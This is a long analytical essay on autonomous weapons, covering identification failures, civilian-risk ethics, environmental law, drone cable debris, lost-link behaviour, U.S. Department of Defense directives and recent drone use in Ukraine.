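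Sailors can discount a missing IFF reply if they know the system has failed, but otherwise they will treat it as a warning. Software has the same problem, so an autonomous weapon needs a way to test its IFF equipment and must stop using silence as evidence when the test fails. Navy officials said the IFF fault also affected other ships, so agreement between two ships might have added little evidence.

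The officer supervising the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after one of the aircrew radioed "Stop shooting at us". The Navy's investigation found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The investigation called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent".

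The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives poor joint training, cohesion and teamwork as the causes and omits the equipment faults. The Navy has nevertheless spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the incident. Both explanations seem necessary, because working IFF would probably have identified the jets, and a better-prepared crew might have noticed that it wasn't working.

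### The men doing push-ups

In August 2007, the crew of a remotely piloted Reaper drone saw four men on a hilltop in eastern Afghanistan at two in the morning. An American raiding party was due nearby within hours, and nobody had reported friendly soldiers on the hill. Anderson (2010), in *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?*, recounts that Colonel David Sullivan, the crew's commander in Nevada, ordered them to begin the ten-minute missile launch sequence, then noticed that two of the men were doing sit-ups and push-ups.

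Sullivan had watched small Taliban units for years and had never seen them exercise. Commanders on the ground were asked to check with their units one last time, and he watched one of the figures pick up a portable phone. The men were American soldiers, and he stopped the strike with minutes to spare.

The records were as wrong here as they were on the *Gettysburg*, but Sullivan had more time than the Patriot crew, a working link, and knowledge of the enemy that wasn't in any database. The exercises made him doubt the identification, and the call to the ground units settled it. The call in effect replaced an IFF query, which those units had no equipment to answer.

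Engineers could train software to recognise push-ups, but only if someone first thought that push-ups mattered. A more general safeguard would be to hold fire whenever people behave in a way that doesn't fit the target description. Without a communications link, though, the aircraft could not make the call that settled the question in this case. One good hunch is also little evidence of how often such hunches are right, and nobody would hear about most of the strikes that officers wrongly called off.

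### How much risk should soldiers bear to spare civilians?

Sullivan's crew could wait because nobody was shooting at them. Soldiers under fire often have to choose between protecting themselves and protecting civilians, and philosophers disagree about how much danger the soldiers should accept.

In a 2005 article on the ethics of fighting terrorism, the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin ranked the people a state should protect. Its own civilians should come first, then foreign civilians under its effective control, then its soldiers, then foreign civilians outside its control. Kasher and Yadlin argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that the state needs a strong reason to endanger him. In their view, terrorists who operate among civilians are responsible for endangering them, but attacks must still be proportionate.

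The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in *The New York Review of Books* in 2009. They imagine Hezbollah fighters seizing an Israeli kibbutz and hiding among the people there, who in different versions are Israelis, foreign volunteers or Lebanese villagers. They argue that the army should take the same care in each case, because the villagers are no more of a threat than the Israelis. Soldiers carry weapons and train to injure others, while civilians do neither. Margalit and Walzer say soldiers must try not to kill civilians, rather than merely not intend to, and must show that they are trying by accepting some risk themselves.

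Margalit and Walzer have the better argument about who may be put at risk, since a family's nationality doesn't make it more dangerous. But Kasher and Yadlin fairly ask how much risk is enough. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer set the limit roughly where taking more risk would almost certainly doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated, which leaves commanders much room to disagree.

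### When the attacker has no life to protect

Removing the crew settles part of this dispute. Kasher and Yadlin rank soldiers' lives above those of some civilians, but an uncrewed aircraft has no soldier aboard. That is why Arkin thought a robot could take risks to spare civilians. Walzer's limit on risk still applies in part, because a destroyed aircraft can't finish its mission and an army that loses too many aircraft will run out.

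The dispute comes up again when friendly troops depend on the aircraft's fire. In an invented example, an enemy vehicle beside the houses is shooting at the patrol, and the aircraft can attack now or spend ten minutes getting a clearer view.

| Option | Expected civilian deaths | Expected deaths in the patrol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Wait, if the patrol has good cover | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
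| Wait, if the patrol has poor cover | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Kasher and Yadlin's order of priority, applied strictly to civilians outside the state's control, favours attacking now whether the patrol's cover is good or poor, provided the attack is proportionate. Counting every life equally, which is close to Hurka's view, favours waiting only if the patrol has good cover. Margalit and Walzer would ask what the commander would do if her own citizens lived in the houses. She would probably wait if the patrol had good cover, but their test gives no clear answer if the cover is poor. The lack of a crew on the aircraft doesn't affect any of these comparisons, because the people at risk are on the ground.

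The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado faced both kinds of risk. Its crew fired in self-defence, and an uncrewed battery could have waited without putting a crew at risk. But the battery's main job was to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles. If a real anti-radiation missile had destroyed it, those troops would have lost that protection even if the battery had no crew.

Losing the link makes the choice even harder. The aircraft may have received a report ten minutes ago that the patrol was under fire, but the patrol may since have escaped, or moved next to the vehicle the aircraft is about to hit. If the software treats that report as current, it may risk harming the families in the houses to protect soldiers who no longer need its fire.

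## Where does damage to the environment enter the decision?

The fuel store on the riverbank, which could foul the river if an attack ruptures its tanks, has played almost no part in the aircraft's decision so far. The law of war bans the worst environmental damage outright and requires attackers to weigh lesser damage against the military advantage.

### The ban and the weighing

Articles 35(3) and 55 of Additional Protocol I prohibit methods of warfare that are intended, or may be expected, to cause "widespread, long-term and ..." damage to the natural environment. No military advantage can justify such damage, so the ban is a hard constraint. It applies only when damage meets all three conditions, which the protocol does not define.

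Murphy, Obregón Gieseken and Gisel (2020), in *Guidelines on the Protection of the Natural Environment in Armed Conflict*, written for the ICRC, suggest that "widespread" means several hundred square kilometres, a figure from a 1976 treaty against manipulating natural processes as a weapon. "Long-term" probably means years, though some of the protocol's negotiators had 20 or 30 years in mind. One example delegates cited was South Vietnam, where 90,000 tons of herbicides had fallen on about 25,000 square kilometres.

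One aircraft is unlikely to cause damage on that scale. In 1999, NATO's bombing of a refinery at Novi Sad and an industrial complex at Pančevo released about 80,000 tons of crude oil into the soil. A committee reporting to the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal still concluded that the damage from the whole campaign fell below the threshold, although it noted a lack of corroborated information.

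The proportionality rule matters more for the fuel store. The ICRC regards the environment as inherently civilian, so an attacker may target a part of it only if that part has become a military objective, and must count incidental damage to the rest. Murphy and colleagues say it would be excessive, for example, to burn down a forest to eliminate one small, unimportant enemy camp. The attacker must also count foreseeable indirect effects. For instance, a strike on a power station may stop a sewage works and pollute the water supply.

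The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires both tests to be met, so its environmental crime is harder to prove than a breach of either rule.

| Rule | Environmental damage it covers | Can military advantage justify the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 35(3) and 55 | Widespread, long-term and severe | No |
| Proportionality | Any incidental damage to civilian parts of the environment | Yes, unless the damage is excessive |
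| Rome Statute | Widespread, long-term and severe, from an attack launched in the knowledge that it will cause this | Yes, unless the damage is clearly excessive |

States disagree about both routes. Murphy and colleagues consider the ban customary law, but they acknowledge contrary practice and report that Israel doesn't accept it as custom. France and the United Kingdom object to applying it to nuclear weapons. The United States (2021) rejects it as custom altogether, calling it "too broad and ambiguous". It also denies that nature is always a civilian object, and says that armies don't generally count damage such as small shell craters when assessing proportionality. A river that supplies a town would probably count under both the American and ICRC views, but a patch of unused scrub might count only under the ICRC's.

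The United States addressed its comments to the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that develops and codifies international law. More than twenty states commented on the commission's draft, according to *The ILC Draft Principles on the Protection of the Environment* (Pantazopoulos, 2022). The final text, *Protection of the environment in relation to armed conflicts* (International Law Commission, 2022), contains 27 principles. They repeat the ban but make it subject to applicable international law, so a state that rejects the ban can keep its position. The United Nations General Assembly took note of the principles without turning them into a treaty.

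### Dams, chemical plants and fuel stores

With a few exceptions, states that have joined Additional Protocol I may not attack dams, dykes or nuclear power stations, even when these are military objectives, if an attack could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The same limit covers other targets nearby, such as a launcher parked below a dam. When the Allies bombed Germany's Möhne and Eder dams in 1943, the floods killed 1,300 people and damaged 3,000 hectares of farmland, according to Murphy and colleagues.

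Chemical plants and fuel stores are not on the protocol's list, so armed forces have to protect them through planning. American planners use a no-strike list of places that forces may not attack, such as hospitals, and a restricted target list of lawful targets that they may attack only under certain conditions, for example with a particular weapon or after a senior officer approves. A chemical plant that supplies an enemy's army could go on the second list. A civilian fuel store beside a moving launcher is harder to protect this way, because the launcher is the target and nobody knows beforehand where it will stop.

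To estimate the effects of a leak, specialists work out how much would escape, how wind or water would carry and dilute it, and who or what is within the area where it would still be harmful. The result depends on how full the tanks are and on the weather that day. The Joint Chiefs' estimate includes only human casualties, not harm to fish or soil.

### Why a spill is hard to weigh

If the store holds 500 tonnes of diesel and the attack has a 10 percent chance of spilling all of it, the expected spill is 50 tonnes. Even if the software calculates this number correctly, using it is difficult for several reasons.

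Most of the harm occurs later and elsewhere. In a river flowing at 1 metre per second, the fuel could travel 86 kilometres in a day. The aircraft's camera covers only the area around the launcher, and the aircraft may leave within minutes. Its damage assessment could accurately record a destroyed launcher and no casualties. If engineers trained the next version of the software on such assessments, the training would never penalise it for a spill.

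There is also no agreed unit for environmental harm. Murphy and colleagues say that damage in an uninhabited desert weighs much less than damage to a reservoir that villagers drink from. Counting tonnes would make a 500-tonne spill on desert sand 25 times as bad as a 20-tonne spill just above a town's water intake. Counting people left without water would make the smaller spill worse, and counting years of recovery might give a third answer.

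To use a weighted sum, someone still has to decide how much environmental damage is as bad as one civilian death. In the earlier example, the small weapon was expected to kill 0.5 civilians. If 100 tonnes of spilled fuel is as bad as one death, the expected spill of 50 tonnes doubles the harm of the attack. If it takes 1,000 tonnes to equal one death, the spill adds only a tenth. The law doesn't set this figure, and few commanders would want to defend either choice in public.

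Separate strikes can also add up to "widespread" damage that no single strike would cause. If 100 strikes each contaminate 3 square kilometres, the total is 300, which is roughly the threshold. Murphy and colleagues think that many small areas may together count as widespread, and that an environment already in poor condition may absorb new damage less well. An aircraft without a radio can't receive a count of earlier strikes, so its own could be the first or the hundredth. The commander can give each aircraft a share of the permitted damage before take-off, but some will leave part of their share unused while others need more.

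Neither the tests of Arkin's ethical governor nor Drinkall's simulated air wars measured whether software could foresee a spill or judge how serious it would be.

### Fixed zones or judgement on board?

A simpler approach is to forbid attacks within a set distance of each hazardous site. Specialists can then make the difficult estimates before take-off, and the aircraft only has to compare positions. This fits the U.S. Department of Defense's requirement that an autonomous weapon complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator, though without a link it can only stop.

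A zone is only as accurate as the map used to draw it, so it may protect an empty storage tank and miss a full tanker lorry that parked an hour ago. An enemy who learns where the zones are may also put launchers inside them.

Zones can also push the fighting towards people. The United States made this objection to the commission's principles, arguing that the law shouldn't favour fighting among civilians over fighting in a remote wildlife refuge. If the launcher is crossing an empty wetland on its way to a village, a zone around the wetland would make the aircraft wait until the launcher was among houses. A planner should therefore check where each zone is likely to move an attack, and may decide that it is better to accept some damage to the wetland.

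Spoofing causes a different failure, in which the software permits an attack that the commander has forbidden. Suppose the commander forbids attacks within 500 metres of the fuel store. The software calculates the launcher's position from the aircraft's own position and the direction and distance to the launcher. If a false satellite signal has shifted the aircraft's calculated position by 300 metres, a launcher 400 metres from the store may appear to be 700 metres away, and the software would then permit the attack.

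Widening the zone to 800 metres would allow for an error of that size, but it would make the forbidden area more than two and a half times as large. The wider zone wouldn't help if the false signal shifted the aircraft's calculated position by several kilometres. The aircraft should therefore hold fire if its satellite position doesn't match its stored images of the ground.

Software that recognises storage tanks through the camera would still work when the satellite position is false, but it would fail in smoke and couldn't see a buried tank. Because the camera and the map have different weaknesses, the safest arrangement is to let either one block an attack, even if the other would allow it. The camera could then prevent an attack on a tanker lorry that the map missed, but it could not cancel a mapped zone just because the tanks looked empty. More launchers would escape under this arrangement.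 The commander would have to write an exception beforehand for a launcher about to fire at a town, as with a cap on civilian deaths.

### What the weapons leave behind

Weapons can also harm the environment without hitting anything hazardous. If 5 percent of munitions fail to explode, firing 100 leaves about five live ones behind. Software that compares weapons by their chance of success counts a dud as a missed target, but doesn't count the danger to a farmer who later ploughs the field. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines and unexploded ordnance, so other rules must cover that danger.

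The Ukrainian ecologist Oleksii Vasyliuk, quoted in Meduza's *Fiber-optic cables used to guide drones are blanketing Ukraine’s front line* (2026), cites estimates that fully demining Ukraine could take about 750 years. Unexploded munitions also make other environmental damage harder to study. *War fires promote short-term alien plant colonization in eastern Ukraine’s pine forests* surveyed plants with drones flown below the treetops, a method suited to forests where mines make walking dangerous.

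Drones have added a new kind of debris: the thin fibre-optic cable through which Russian and Ukrainian forces steer many of their attack drones. The cable unwinds in flight and stays where it falls. Jamming doesn't affect it, so the operator keeps a clear picture and can still call off the attack. For short flights, this is an alternative to letting the drone choose its own target.

In *Systematic Framework for Rapid Assessment of Emerging Technological Contamination*, a 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Lyudmyla and Oleksii Antypenko calculate that the two armies left 13,080 tonnes of cable in 2024 and 2025, plus or minus 35 percent. For Ukraine, they assume that 5 percent of one million drones used cable in 2024 and 6 percent of four million in 2025, or 290,000 drones in total. At 10 kilometres of cable per drone and about 1.2 kilograms per kilometre, that comes to 3,480 tonnes.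 They attribute the other 9,600 tonnes to Russia.

These are calculations from production figures, and nobody has weighed the cable on the ground. Some of the assumptions probably make the total too high. The four million Ukrainian drones are the yearly capacity that factories had reached by November 2025, not the number they built that year. The Russian figure for 2025 assumes that the manufacturer built drones all year at the monthly rate it had reached by September. Other assumptions push the total down, because the Russian figure covers only one model and many drones now fly much further than the assumed 10 kilometres.

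The Antypenkos also estimate 4,176 tonnes from field observations, which is the weight of 2,900 kilometres of cable for every kilometre of a 1,200-kilometre front. 404 Media's *War and data centers are driving up the cost of fiber optic* (2026), citing the *Kyiv Post*, puts the two armies' use at 50 to 60 million kilometres a year, which would be at least 60,000 tonnes at the same weight per kilometre. The evidence supports a total of thousands of tonnes, and perhaps far more.

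The cable's material is uncertain too. The Antypenkos assume the fibre is plastic and estimate that it will shed 130 tonnes of microplastic a year, but Counter-IED Report's *Ukraine* describes "glass cobwebs" in the fields. If most of the fibre is glass with a plastic coating, the microplastic estimate is probably too high, though the cable would still entangle animals.

Meduza reports that Ukrainian soldiers freed a sparrowhawk from fibre-optic drone cable in November 2025 and an owl in January 2026, and that most of the birds known to have been hurt or killed are owls. Some birds have built nests from the cable. A biologist quoted in The Straits Times' *Bird nests of fibre-optic cables show war's impact on Ukraine* said it might strengthen a nest as well as trap the birds. These cases show that the cable harms individual animals, but not how much it affects populations. Research on soil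 and plants has barely begun, and according to UWEC's *Fiber optic web*, scientists can so far only infer the effects from what they know about other plastics. An agricultural scientist quoted by Meduza expects the drones' lithium batteries to harm farmland more than the cable does.

The legal ban would be hard to apply to this debris. The Antypenkos think cable may lie across 40,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, and acrylic plastic may last for centuries. But the ban depends on how widespread and long-lasting the damage is, rather than the litter itself, and nobody has yet shown that the damage is severe.

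One 10-kilometre flight leaves about 12 kilograms of cable. Someone estimating the damage from a single attack would count that as nothing, so only someone planning the whole campaign can sensibly limit the litter. For an attack beside houses, the litter seems a minor harm compared with the benefit of having an operator who can still see the target and stop the strike. However, the launcher in the example may be too far away for a cable to reach.

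## What should the weapon do when it loses contact with command?

The aircraft in the example is too far from its launcher to use a fibre-optic cable, so it depends on radio. When the radio fails, the software has to follow an instruction that somebody wrote before take-off. That person can choose from at least six responses, any of which can be wrong.

### Six responses and what they can cost

| Response | What the aircraft does | What happens if this is the wrong choice |
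|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies home | The launcher fires or escapes, and friendly air defences may mistake the aircraft for an enemy |
| Wait | Circles or climbs to regain the link | Fuel runs down and the launcher moves, perhaps in among more houses |
| Hold fire | Keeps tracking the launcher without attacking | The launcher fires while the aircraft watches |
| Attack only approved targets | Finishes an attack on the vehicle the operator selected | Civilians have arrived, or the software is now tracking a different vehicle |
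| Continue within preset limits | Searches for and attacks anything that fits its orders | It attacks something its commander did not foresee, perhaps more than once |
| Disable itself | Makes its weapons safe, then lands or destroys itself | The wreck falls on somebody, or the army loses an aircraft over a brief interruption |

Returning, waiting and holding fire all leave the launcher intact, so the harm that follows depends on what the launcher's crew does next. But nobody can undo a strike, whereas an aircraft that waits can still attack if the link comes back.

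Whether waiting helps depends on why the link failed. If a hill is blocking the signal, climbing for a minute may restore it. If the enemy is jamming it, the outage may last as long as the enemy wants. The software may be unable to distinguish these cases, so a designer might have it wait for a fixed time and then do something else.

Returning to base is risky because the aircraft has to find its way home and its own side has to recognise it. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base with a faulty IFF transmitter. An uncrewed aircraft with a jammed radio may look just as suspicious, and it may still be carrying its munitions.

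Attacking approved targets and continuing within preset limits differ mainly in how many wrong attacks one mistake can cause. If the operator approved one particular launcher, the aircraft can make only one wrong attack, but if its orders cover every launcher in the valley, a fault in its recognition software could lead it to attack several lorries, mistaking them for launchers.

Designers can also combine responses. For example, an aircraft might finish an attack if it is seconds from impact, but otherwise hold fire, climb to look for a signal and fly home when its fuel runs low.

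### Who can call off the attack?

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. This duty continues after launch, so an operator who sees a crowd gather around the targeted launcher may have to stop an attack that was lawful when it began.

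The article doesn't specify who must do this, but the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol applies the duty mainly to the people carrying out the attack, who are often best placed to see that something has changed. That means the pilot of a crewed aircraft, or the operator of a remotely operated one for as long as the link works.

| What changes after the link fails | Who could find out | What could stop the attack |
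|---|---|---|
| A family walks up to the launcher | The aircraft's camera may show it | The software, if someone programmed it to |
| The launcher's crew surrenders | The aircraft's camera may show it | The software, if it can recognise a surrender |
| Families take shelter in a warehouse beside the launcher | The commander, from other reports | Nothing |
| The friendly patrol changes its route | The commander | Nothing |
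| The two sides agree a ceasefire | The commander | Nothing |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for building legal controls into AI systems, lists the loss of recall among the legal risks of military AI. It also suggests recording when someone withdraws a system's authority and when the system stops. For an aircraft out of contact, the delay between the two could be hours, and recording it would help investigators but wouldn't shorten it.

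The ICRC's version of the customary rule requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel such an attack. One could argue that an army doesn't break this rule when it has no way to recall its weapon, since nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But if that were the whole answer, an army could escape the duty by buying weapons it can't recall.

Article 57 also requires attackers to take feasible precautions when they choose their weapons and methods, which suggests a stricter reading. Under that reading, if the aircraft may be out of contact for an hour, the commander has to consider before launch whether the facts are likely to stay the same that long, and whether a weapon with a more reliable link could carry out the attack.

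Software can carry out some of the duty for her. She might set the aircraft to break off the attack if its camera detects people within a certain distance of the launcher. But, like Arkin's ethical governor, the software responds only to what somebody has listed. If its instructions list only people on foot, the attack will go ahead even after an ambulance pulls up.

### How quickly information goes out of date

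Suppose a surveillance drone shows at noon that there are no civilians in the area around the launcher, and that civilians then have a 5 percent chance of entering it in each ten minutes. These numbers are invented. The chance that nobody enters in the first ten minutes is 0.95, and the chance that nobody enters for an hour is 0.95 multiplied by itself six times, or about 0.74. So there is about a 26 percent chance that somebody has entered by one o'clock. In general:

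chance that civilians have entered = 1 − 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of ten-minute periods

| Time since the last check | Chance that civilians have entered |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5% |
| 20 minutes | 10% |
| 30 minutes | 14% |
| 1 hour | 26% |
| 2 hours | 46% |

A commander can turn this into a time limit. If she accepts a 10 percent chance that civilians have entered, the aircraft may attack for about 20 minutes after the last check. The limit has to run from that check, not from when the link fails. If the surveillance images were already 15 minutes old when the link failed, the aircraft has only five minutes left to attack.

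Limiting the search area also helps keep the information recent. Suppose the commander wants the aircraft to search four areas like this one, and the surveillance drone needs ten minutes to check each. When the drone finishes the last area, its information about the first is 30 minutes old, so there is a 14 percent chance that civilians have entered the first area since it was checked. A larger area also takes the aircraft longer to search, so the information is even older by the time the aircraft finds a target.

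The aircraft can partly make up for this by looking again before it fires. Suppose its camera detects civilians 80 percent of the time and never reports civilians who aren't there. If it looks after an hour and sees nobody, the chance that civilians are present falls from 26 percent to about 7 percent, roughly what it was 14 minutes after the check. If smoke cuts the detection rate to 40 percent, the chance falls only to 18 percent, which is above the commander's limit, so the aircraft should hold fire.

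This calculation assumes that anyone who enters the area stays there, so it overstates the risk if people soon leave. It also assumes that people arrive at a constant rate, which is less realistic because a curfew may end or shelling in the next village may send families onto the road. If the rate doubles to 10 percent, the commander's limit falls from 20 minutes to 10, but an aircraft that has lost contact will keep using the 20-minute limit.

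Other information goes out of date at different rates. A map of the river may be good for years, while the patrol's position may be useless within minutes. The aircraft needs a separate time limit for each fact that its permission to attack depends on, and it should stop when the first limit expires.

### What the American directives require

In 2012, the U.S. Department of Defense included a rule for lost communications in the first version of its directive on autonomous weapons. If communications were poor or lost, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms were not to select and attack any target that an authorised person had not already selected. The department kept the rule when it amended the directive in 2017, but the 2023 version doesn't contain it.

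| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not choose new targets | No separate rule |
| Limits within which the weapon must complete an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| What it must do if it can't | Stop, or "seek" an operator's input before continuing | Stop, or "obtain" an operator's input before continuing |
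| What testing and other measures must achieve | "Ensure" that it does this | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does this |

The deletion matters less than it appears to. Even under the old rule, three senior officials could approve a weapon that didn't comply. Under the 2023 directive, a drone designed to choose new targets when its link fails would still count as autonomous and generally need approval from senior officials.

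Even so, the department has removed a useful design requirement. Under the 2012 rule, engineers had to make sure the weapon would not choose its own targets if its radio failed. The 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what people intend the weapon to do, so it gives less guidance on a weapon that does something else by accident when the signal drops.

Other changes in wording are stricter. The 2012 requirement to "seek" input became a requirement to "obtain" it in 2023. Read literally, an aircraft that asked for instructions and got no reply might have complied with the old wording but would not comply with the new. The new limit on area also matters more when the link is down, because nobody can notice that the aircraft is straying and call it back.

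Neither version requires a weapon to stop just because it has lost contact. Under the 2023 wording, the aircraft may continue as long as it stays within its limits, so the protection depends on how tight those limits are. An order to search one valley for 20 minutes and an order to search a whole province all day could both satisfy this requirement.

The department doesn't appear to have explained publicly why it dropped the rule on lost communications. An unnamed defence official did explain a different deletion, of a phrase about losing "control" of a system to unauthorised parties, at a January 2023 briefing that Human Rights Watch attended. The official said the department had removed the phrase "for technical accuracy" and because people kept asking what "control" meant.

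Human Rights Watch welcomed the new geographic limit in its review of the directive, but criticised the change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" as a weakening. It did not discuss the rule on lost communications, which is surprising because few other parts of the old directive dealt so directly with a weapon that has lost contact with its operators.

The directive's wording may change again, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days. Blycha and colleagues, writing in November, found no public evidence of whether the Pentagon had done so.

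### Can commanders decide in advance?

If nobody can make decisions during the attack, a commander can try to make them beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", in which the commander would record what a weapon may do while out of contact and accept responsibility for it. The proposal is modelled on advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide.

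The document would describe the weapon, the conditions in which people can rely on it, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also set out who is responsible for which functions, what should happen to a damaged aircraft, and what the aircraft must record for investigators. The commander would prepare the document with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers, using simulations that could slow down a seconds-long attack or speed up a weeks-long patrol so that people can follow each decision.

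The main advantage is that a commander who spends a week on these decisions can ask questions that an operator with 20 seconds has no time for. Devitt argues that a commander who received only part of the facts can't be fully responsible, just as a patient's directive may be invalid if doctors gave the patient misleading information. So if a manufacturer showed the commander how well its software recognises launchers in sunshine but left out the results in smoke, she would be much less responsible for the decisions she signed.

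Medical experience with advance care directives gives some reason for doubt. Devitt reports that they have helped in some cases, such as with dementia patients, but that despite extensive research they have not been linked to the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and they may face different choices from the ones they discussed. She warns armies to take this seriously because war is at least as unpredictable.

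She also suggests that weapons may be easier to plan for than patients, because designers can restrict what a weapon does and it won't change its mind about the agreement. But much of the difficulty in medicine comes from changing circumstances, and those affect weapons too. Doctors and relatives can also interpret a patient's directive at the bedside, whereas nobody is on board the aircraft to interpret its instructions when the launcher's crew does something unexpected.

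Officers have had the same problem with plans for human soldiers. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Soldiers can depart from a plan that is going wrong, but a weapon that could do so would no longer be bound by its directive.

A commander also can't write an instruction for every situation. If ten yes-or-no facts matter, such as whether the launcher is moving or whether anyone is on the road, they can combine in 1,024 ways. It would be more realistic to list a few permitted attacks and order the weapon to hold fire in every other case. But holding fire can also be morally wrong. Devitt says commanders must answer for what their systems fail to do, and asks whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to help people stranded at sea.

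Blycha and colleagues propose a mission plan that sets an area, a period and a class of target. The weapon loses its permission to act when it reaches any of these limits, even if it can't contact anyone. In their example, a fictional rescue drone in the mountains carries a separate chip that checks each manoeuvre against the plan and blocks any outside it. When the link returns, the drone sends back its records and receives any order to stop.

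They have not tested the scheme on weapons, and leave its use in lethal ones to a later paper. The three limits would also not be equally reliable under jamming. The aircraft can enforce a time limit with its own clock, but it must know its position to enforce an area limit and recognise vehicles correctly to enforce a target limit. The time limit is therefore probably the best backstop when position and recognition are in doubt.

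They also propose that software supervising an AI system should be able to narrow the system's authority but never widen it, which would suit an aircraft that has lost contact. Under this rule, new evidence from the camera could cancel the attack on the launcher but could not add a second vehicle to the list of targets. The aircraft would miss some real launchers, but a recognition error could not give it permission that the commander had withheld.

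### Weapons built to work without a link

Some weapons don't need a communications link. Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until its receiver picks up a type of radar signal it was programmed to attack, then dives at the source. The original version reportedly destroys itself if it finds no radar.

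The Harpy in effect continues within preset limits from the moment of launch. Its fuel limits how long and where it can search, and its list of signals limits what it can target. These limits are fairly safe against a radar in open desert, because few civilian objects transmit the same signals. But the original Harpy detected only signals, so it could not tell if a family had camped beside the radar. The company's later Harop has a camera and a link that let an operator call off an attack, so at least one manufacturer thought that ability worth adding.

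The Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge, is often cited as the first autonomous weapon to have attacked people. The claim comes from a March 2021 report by a United Nations panel of experts on Libya. The panel wrote that in 2020, as forces allied to the government in Tripoli pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops, remotely piloted drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and soldiers. It added that the autonomous systems could attack without a data connection to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

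The report doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 chose a human target by itself. It groups the drone with other weapons and doesn't identify any attack in which the software selected the target, or any death from such an attack. It describes the systems as programmed to work without a connection, but an army can own a drone with an autonomous mode and still fly it by hand. The manufacturer's chief executive later denied that the drone can select and attack a target unless an operator tells it to.

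Wreckage may never show whether a person steered a drone into a lorry or the drone found the lorry on its own, because both leave much the same debris. Investigators would need the drone's software settings and flight records. Unless armies have to keep these and hand them over, future cases may be just as unclear.

### Drones that finish the attack in Ukraine

The evidence from Ukraine is better, though most of it concerns a more limited function called target lock. According to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* (August 2026), an operator finds a target on the video feed and marks it. If jamming then cuts the satellite navigation, the video or the command link, the software keeps following the target until the drone hits it. Many Ukrainian drones now have this function, said Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment and former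 drone operator.

A weapon can lose contact even when no one is jamming it. Zhluktenko explained that the Hornet, a strike drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and that steep dives can turn its antenna away from the satellites. Diving at the target may therefore leave the operator unable to call off the attack in the last seconds.

Target lock corresponds to attacking only approved targets, and the US directive would class it as semi-autonomous in most cases. Its main advantage is that it leaves little time for civilians to enter the area. At the invented rate of 5 percent per ten minutes, the chance that they enter in the last ten seconds is below 0.1 percent. The bigger danger is probably that the software loses the marked vehicle behind smoke or a tree and starts following another.

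In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used drones hidden in lorries to attack Russian airbases. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports Ukraine's claim that some drones that lost their signal used AI to follow a planned route and armed their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. If so, the software had to do more than follow a target an operator had just marked. But parked bombers are large, distinctive and usually far from houses, so success against them is weak evidence of how the drones would perform against a launcher in a village.

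Reports of how well these drones work mix several kinds of figure:

- Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. This is a broad estimate, not the result of a controlled trial. Taking the middle of each range, an army would need between one and two drones per hit instead of about seven.
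- Ukraine said that Operation Spiderweb hit 41 aircraft, UNIAN reports. American officials told Reuters the same month that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10. Neither count shows how many of the successful drones had lost their link, so neither is a success rate for the AI.
- Zhluktenko called target lock "quite useful" in 2026, which is an experienced user's judgement but not a measurement. El HuffPost and UNIAN both relay the same interview with Business Insider, so they don't confirm each other.

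All of these figures measure how often drones hit the intended target, so a hit on a wrongly chosen lorry would count as a success. They don't show how often the target was the right one or how many bystanders the drones harmed.

Accounts also differ on how much the software decides. Zhluktenko said that people are still significantly involved in every system now on the battlefield, above all in choosing targets. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said that the operator guides the drone to the target's area, and the drone then searches for and identifies the target itself. He warned that if a drone flies 200 kilometres on its own, an error on the way could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians. Both accounts may be accurate, since the two men may have been describing different drones.

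### Why stopping invites jamming

A weapon that stops when it loses its link gives the enemy a strong reason to jam it. Suppose an army sends ten aircraft, each with a 60 percent chance of destroying its target, against ten launchers. If the aircraft turn back when the radio fails, jamming saves six launchers on average. If they continue, jamming saves none, but the commander can't recall them when a ceasefire begins or families move in beside a launcher.

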